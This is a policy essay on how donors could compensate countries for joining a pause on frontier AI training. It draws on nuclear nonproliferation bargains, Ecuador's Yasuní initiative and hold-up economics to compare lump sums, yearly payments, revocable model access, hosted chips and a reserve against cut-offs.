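Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's 2014 paper *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium from used fuel, both of which can also produce material for a bomb. The result is awkward for the treaty because the agency that checks for cheating was supplying some of the relevant skills.

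One objection to both studies is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor. Controlling for threats and wealth reduces this problem but can't account for secret intentions. Mark Bell showed in 2016 that the factors scholars usually cite poorly predict which countries will seek nuclear weapons, which is unsurprising with so few cases.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller disputed the wider conclusion. He found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. Miller argues that an energy programme attracts foreign attention and makes sanctions more damaging, since the country depends on suppliers for fuel and parts. He and Fuhrmann could both be right, because Fuhrmann studied agreements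 and Miller studied energy programmes, and a country can sign an agreement without building a power station.

The type of help probably matters more than the amount. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries receiving sensitive help, such as weapon designs or enrichment plants, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This fits Brown and Kaplow's result on the fuel cycle. For AI, the sensitive items would be training methods and large groups of chips, while a crop-disease application would be less sensitive, like a hospital's radiotherapy machine. The United States and its partners acted on this distinction in 1994, when they promised North Korea reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material.

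Miller's argument also gives some support to in-kind compensation. A country that relies on regular chip deliveries or a hosted model could lose them if inspectors catch it cheating. Weights or methods would not give it the same reason to comply, because once it has them it no longer needs the supplier.

AI is a harder case than nuclear technology in two ways. A model, unlike a reactor, can be copied. And a nuclear weapon requires a government that wants one, whereas people who fear superintelligence think a well-meaning AI project could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Studies of which governments chose to seek weapons offer little evidence about such accidents.

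### Whether refusal makes countries build their own

Refusing to share technology can also spread it. In 1946 the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions on computing similarly give countries a reason to evade them or create separate supply chains. Chinese companies now do both by renting chips abroad and developing domestic ones.

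The argument is strongest for access to models. If a country can't use a foreign model in its schools and ministries, it has more reason to train its own, and each new project leaves the country with engineers and chips that could serve other purposes. Access is also among the safer things to share, so donors lose little by being generous with it.

The argument is much weaker for chips. Britain already had people who knew how to make a bomb, but few countries have anyone who can make an advanced chip, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. Refusal could therefore work in most countries for most of a long pause. The main exception is China, which would have to join for the pause to work.

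Giving chips and methods to many countries could also make AI development less safe after the pause ends. Once frontier training is legal again, a dozen countries might have the staff and machines to compete, and some would be in a hurry to catch up. Dennis and colleagues report a concern that more competitors at the frontier would put developers under more pressure to skip safety tests.

### Safeguards

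Checking who uses a model is the easiest safeguard, and the distillation campaigns show its limits. American companies had already blocked users in China, but some got around the block through transfer stations. A donor could check users more easily, because it could issue credits to named hospitals and universities. It would still have to detect a university account passing answers to someone else.

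The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for signs of distillation, including new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A health ministry starting to translate ten million patient records would produce both. The agencies also advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, to make the copied data less useful. Altered answers could be dangerous in a hospital that was wrongly suspected. A contract for guaranteed access should forbid secret changes to the answers and instead require the owner to suspend a suspicious account and tell the recipient.

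Monitored hosting deals better with unauthorised training and resale. The chips stay in a data centre where inspectors or the operator can see what kind of workload is running. Dennis and colleagues suggest cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a risky model. They also say controls built into the chips need much more research. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to chips at first, which is expensive in a country with many small sites.

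If monitoring fails, a country compensated with a data centre could lose the use of it through no fault of its own. Barnett describes switching chips off as the last resort when governments do not trust the monitoring. The agreement could promise the country cash or inference from another site if its chips were switched off.

Restricting what a model can do is the best defence against misuse by people the donor has already approved. The owner could turn off fine-tuning, block detailed questions about dangerous viruses, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI say distillers try to extract. The donor could approve exceptions for particular laboratories.

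These restrictions reduce the value of the gift, but perhaps by less than donors fear. In the earlier example with idle chips, $100 million of credits was worth $86 million to a country with a software industry and cost the donor $47.5 million. Suppose the loss of fine-tuning halved the value of each extra dollar of credits, from 80 to 40 cents. The gift would then be worth $58 million, or $1.22 for every dollar it cost the donor. A country that mainly wanted to adapt the model to its own language would lose more, but the donor could do the fine-tuning for it using data the country supplied.

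## Which promises of compensation are likely to be kept

A donor and a recipient can agree on the form of compensation and still not trust each other to keep the deal. The recipient may fear that payments will stop once it has closed its AI laboratory and the engineers have found other jobs. The donor may fear that the recipient will take the money or the chips and train frontier AI anyway. No court could force either government to keep its word. Dennis and colleagues expect poorer countries to be sceptical, partly because rich countries often miss the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023.

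### Who could hold up whom

Economists call it hold-up when one side demands better terms because the other has already made a sacrifice that is expensive to reverse. Suppose a country needs $20 million a year to make a ten-year pause worthwhile. After five years its laboratory is gone, and rebuilding it would cost $60 million. If the country left then, it would gain $20 million a year for the remaining five years, minus the $60 million, for a net gain of $40 million. It would therefore stay for anything above $8 million a year, so the donor could cut the payment to just over $8 million.

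If the donor pays a lump sum of $200 million on the first day, the recipient country keeps the money whether or not it stays in the pause, so it would gain by leaving at once. Even after its laboratory was gone, it would gain by leaving until about three years before the end of the pause, when the cost of rebuilding would cancel the gain. Penalties for leaving, such as the loss of chip imports under MIRI's draft treaty, would make leaving less attractive.

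| Form | What the recipient loses if the donor stops | What the donor loses if the recipient leaves | Who has the stronger hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | Nothing | Everything it paid | Recipient |
| Yearly payments | All later payments | At most one year's payment | Neither at first; the donor once rebuilding is expensive |
| Revocable access | A service that its hospitals and ministries may depend on | Almost nothing | Donor |
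| Installed hardware | Repairs and replacements | The hardware, which the recipient could use for training | Recipient, unless the supplier can switch it off |

A deposit would make yearly payments safer for the recipient. In the example, cutting the payment would save the donor up to $12 million a year, or $60 million over five years. The donor could leave $60 million with a neutral trustee, who would give it to the recipient if the donor cut the payments without good reason. The donor would then gain nothing by doing so. The trustee would return the deposit to the donor if the recipient broke the agreement, but somebody would have to decide whether it had, and the two governments might not accept the decision.

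### Why donors put off paying

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2011) explains why a buyer might not pay for conservation in the first place. The owner of a forest can gain M by cutting it down. The buyer would then lose V, which is larger than M, so a price between the two would benefit both. But the buyer loses nothing while the forest is standing. If the owner expects to be paid next year, it will leave the trees alone, and the buyer then has no reason to pay this year.

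The likely result is a standoff in which each side acts unpredictably. The buyer has to pay often enough to keep the owner waiting, and the owner has to cut often enough to make the buyer pay. If guarding the forest costs nothing, the buyer's yearly chance of paying, b, and the owner's yearly chance of cutting, c, are

b = M(1 − δ) / (δ(P − M))

c = P(1 − δ) / (V − δP)

where δ is what a dollar next year is worth today. With M at 40, P at 60, V at 100 and δ at 0.95, b is about 11% and c about 7%. The owner then cuts down the forest before the buyer pays in more than a third of cases.

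In Harstad's model, a single buyer with some power to bargain over the price may pay at once, but payment is delayed when there are several buyers. A pause would therefore do better with one fund and fixed contributions than with many separate donors. Donors would have less reason to delay paying a country that was already training large models, since every month would bring the harm closer, and they would be most tempted to delay paying a country with no AI project. In the model, a forest owner also gets paid sooner when cutting down the trees is more profitable. Some countries might therefore start AI projects to get paid sooner.

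In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if the rest of the world paid it $3.6 billion, half of what it expected to earn from drilling. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), donors had committed $52.2 million to a UN-run trust fund by August 2013 and deposited $10.2 million, less than 0.3% of the request. (Higher totals, such as the $336 million in Ramón Sánchez's *The Yasuní-ITT Initiative* (2025), probably include pledges outside the fund.) President Rafael Correa then withdrew the offer and prepared to drill.

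Italy accounted for most of the money that donors promised but did not deposit. It had deposited $3.9 million of the $44.1 million it promised, while the other contributors together had deposited 77% of what they promised. So Ecuador's main problem was that few governments promised much, and it might have had the same problem if it had asked for goods instead of money.

To reassure donors, Ecuador offered certificates that entitled them to a refund if it ever extracted the oil, but the refund carried no interest. For a donor that could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a refund after ten years would have been worth 61 cents on the dollar. The guarantee also came from a government that had defaulted on foreign bonds in 2008.

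Ramón Sánchez discusses other explanations for the failure, including the 2008 financial crisis and, above all, donors' fear that other countries with oil or forests would ask for the same thing. A German minister said in 2011 that paying into the fund would "set a precedent that could ultimately prove very costly". Germany later promised $47 million for the park itself, bypassing the fund. A pause could raise a similar fear, because other countries would learn from each payment what they could ask for.

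Correa also publicly prepared to drill if the money did not come. *Toward a revolutionary path* (Martin and Scholz, 2014) lists this among the reasons for the failure. It is hard to see what else Ecuador could have done, since the buyer in Harstad's model pays only because the owner might cut down the forest. But Correa's preparations also made donors doubt that Ecuador would keep its side of a deal.

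Later events partly support those doubts. In 2023, 59% of Ecuador's voters chose to stop drilling in the area without compensation. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador Officials Ignore Rainforest Protection Referendum* (2025) reports that the Constitutional Court gave the government until August 2024 to close the wells. By May 2026 it had closed only 10 of 247, according to a Waorani leader interviewed in Mongabay's *Ecuador failing to end Yasuni oil drilling* (2026). A government receiving $3.6 billion might have done better, but it would still have been tempted to keep producing oil.

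### Nuclear fuel for Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *Trilateral Statement* (1994), under which Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia and Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle them. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the valuable uranium in the warheads with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. Within ten months, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads.

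Ukraine gave up its warheads as Russia delivered the fuel, so neither country had to trust the other very far. Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* describes the fuel as arriving on an agreed schedule. If it had stopped coming, Ukraine could have kept the remaining warheads. The exchange continued after Ukraine elected a new president in July 1994, and the last warheads left the country by June 1996.

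Ukraine also received a less concrete promise, the security assurances that the United States, Britain and Russia gave it in December 1994. Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, written for the *Trilateral Statement*'s twentieth anniversary in January 2014, judged that Ukraine had satisfied its key demands on security, compensation and assistance. Two months later Russia annexed Crimea, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) says the other signatories did not do enough to stop it. Ukraine had already given up its nuclear weapons, so it could no longer withhold them to press for the promise to be kept.

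Ukraine had strong reasons to cooperate apart from the fuel, since refusing would have left it facing Russia alone. But the contrast between the fuel and the assurances is useful for designing a pause. A country could dismantle a large stock of chips in ten batches and receive a tenth of its payment for each, but it could not hand over ten years of not training models in batches. The nearest equivalent would be a small payment after each successful inspection, with no large payment promised for the end.

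### Oil and reactors for North Korea

The United States made a different nuclear bargain with North Korea in October 1994. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* sets out the terms. North Korea would freeze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an international consortium would build it two nuclear power reactors, the first by 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was finished. North Korea would dismantle its old facilities only when the second new reactor was nearly complete.

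Most of the oil arrived, though often late. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, put deliveries at 1.9 million tons by July 1999. Four and a half years at the full rate would have brought 2.25 million tons, but the *Agreed Framework* (1994) allowed deliveries to build up gradually. US senators heard at a 1998 hearing that the consortium was $47 million in debt and behind on its deliveries, and that North Korea was accusing the United States of breaking its promises.

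The trouble arose partly because the United States had promised a fixed quantity of oil instead of a fixed sum of money. The Congressional Research Service (2001) put the cost of the oil at $100 million to $120 million for 2001, or $200 to $240 a ton, and the government had to find the money every year. A donor that promised a fixed quantity of inference would also risk higher costs if computing became scarce.

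The reactors went much worse. Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that most estimates put completion well beyond 2010. A reactor that takes nine years to build needs political support through at least two American presidential elections, whereas a shipment of oil needs funding from only one budget. A promised data centre would be quicker to build, but in a poor country without spare electricity it could still take long enough for a new government to take office and cancel it.

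The bargain collapsed in late 2002. American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on enriching uranium, and in November the consortium stopped the oil. In December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities and expelled the inspectors. In January it said it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cutting off the oil did not bring North Korea back into compliance. It could retaliate quickly because it had frozen the facilities without destroying them.

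The form of the compensation probably explains the delays better than it explains the collapse. North Korea had cheated, and the new Bush administration included people who had opposed the bargain from the start. One of them, John Bolton, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". The bargain also achieved something while it lasted. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that North Korea could have had up to 100 nuclear weapons by then without it.

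### Whether revocable access is leverage or coercion

A donor that can cut off access to a model can stop misuse at once and give the recipient a reason not to cheat. But the recipient has to worry that the donor could use the same power to win a trade dispute or a vote at the UN. Dennis and colleagues warn that an arrangement could start out favourable and become coercive as the country's dependence grows. A tax office that has replaced its telephone staff with a model can't rehire them in a week, so losing access could hurt the country more than having it ever helped. November's American chip rule is a recent example of a supplier government changing its terms.

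Dennis and colleagues add that even well-meant safety conditions can be partly coercive. If donated computing comes with monitoring that the recipient can't remove, the recipient has less freedom to use the computing for its own goals. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose unequal rules have become more contentious over time.

A country that could restart an AI project can resist coercion by threatening to leave the pause, as North Korea left its bargain. Most developing countries could not restart one, so they are the most vulnerable to threats to cut off their access. They are also the least able to cheat by training a frontier model, so donors have the least need to threaten them. A fair contract might let the donor immediately suspend individual accounts for misuse, but require an independent finding that the government had broken the pause before the whole country lost access.

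Recipients could also spread their access among several suppliers. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, want poorer countries to have access that does not rely too heavily on the United States or China, and suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand it. This would be difficult in a pause, because American and Chinese companies own the strongest models and the two governments, which would be enforcing the same agreement, could cut off access together. A downloaded model on local chips would be weaker, but nobody could withdraw it, so a ministry could keep one tested and ready for its most important services.

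International hosting is a stronger protection. An organisation in which donors and recipients had equal votes, like the committee that runs the ozone fund, could operate the data centres and decide when to suspend a country. The companies that own the models would have to trust the organisation's staff not to leak the weights. The host country could still seize the machines, and chip suppliers could refuse to replace them, so several sites would be safer than one.

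### A reserve against cut-offs

The nuclear industry has a cheaper arrangement, which is used only when ordinary trade fails. The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal fuel supply for political reasons. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million if governments added $100 million, which they did. The bank opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds 90 tons, enough to run one large reactor for about three years.

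A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, at the market price, only if it can't get fuel elsewhere and has accepted IAEA inspections that have found no unresolved problems. The IAEA's member states agreed these conditions in advance and left the decision on each request to the agency's director general, so a supplier that has cut a country off can't simply veto the sale. The agency delivered the reserve it had promised, but no country is known to have used it. This may be because the bank discourages cut-offs, or because the fuel market was reliable anyway. The bank is not entirely independent, because Kazakhstan is landlocked and the IAEA had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China.

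An AI reserve would consist of chips and permission to run certain models on them. Suppose 20 countries each use $100 million of inference a year. A reserve that could serve two of them at a time would need a tenth of the total capacity. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, chips last only a few years, so leaving them idle would be wasteful. The reserve could instead rent them to customers who agreed to give them up at short notice.

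The owners would have to deposit copies of their models in the reserve before any dispute began, since a company would be unlikely to do so after its government had ordered a cut-off. If they feared theft, the reserve could instead hold models that anyone can already download. That would protect basic services, but not access to the best models. The reserve would also be too small if a donor cut off all 20 countries at once.

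Donors could keep their leverage against cheating if the reserve refused countries that independent inspectors had caught cheating, as the uranium bank would. A reserve would mostly weaken donors' ability to make other demands, so a donor that didn't plan to make any would lose little by agreeing to it.

The four precedents are too few and too different to settle which form of compensation is most reliable. Small deliveries of goods did fairly well in Ukraine and North Korea, and promises that depended on goodwill many years later did badly. But how much the donors wanted each deal could explain these results as much as the form of compensation does. The United States and Russia badly wanted the warheads out of Ukraine, while few governments cared nearly as much about leaving the oil under Yasuní in the ground.

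### What each form is worth when the pause ends

A donor could keep its promise fully and still leave the recipient with very little. If costs again fell 13-fold a year once training resumed, a fixed amount of work from a named model would lose more than 90% of its value in the first year.

| Form | What happens when training resumes |
|---|---|
| Money already paid | Keeps its value |
| Yearly payments | Stop, along with most of the losses they covered |
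| Access to named models | Loses most of its value as better models appear |
| Credits in dollars | Keep their value if they also cover new models |
| Chips | Can train larger models, but lose value once better chips arrive |
| Skills and research institutes | Keep their value, and may be worth more |

Chips, like AI shares, could give their owner a reason to want the pause to end. Access to old models gives a recipient a reason to want the pause to continue, because the access is worth most while the pause lasts. But a recipient that expected a short pause would value this access less from the start.

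The compensation needed for a pause therefore depends partly on how long it would last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limit on training. The limit would then rise in steps. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

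Under that plan, a 20-year guarantee of access could outlast the pause by 15 years, so the recipient would want a clause that replaced the named model whenever a better one went on sale. Payments could shrink as the limit rose, because the recipient would be giving up less. A country that had closed its laboratory would still face a loss when the pause ended, because its rivals would restart with theirs intact. The agreement could include a final payment for rebuilding, which would be $60 million in the earlier example.

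The decision to extend would also create a new chance for hold-up. If every member had to consent, a small country could demand far more than its losses, while the donor could offer less to a country that no longer had its laboratory. The original agreement could prevent both by setting the payment for the two extra years. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could make the decision if unanimity looks unlikely, but countries outside that group would lose most of their power to bargain for compensation.

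Finke would let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The notice period affects how often donors should pay. If the country in the example received its $20 million every January and gave notice the next day, it would keep about $13 million for months in which it was free to train. Paying it $5 million every three months would avoid this, because the notice period would be longer than the three months each payment covered.

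Members may also disagree about whether a departure is legitimate. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than 20 years later. If a country's departure from a pause were similarly disputed, a trustee holding the donor's deposit would need to know whose judgement to follow, so the agreement would have to name an arbitrator at the start.
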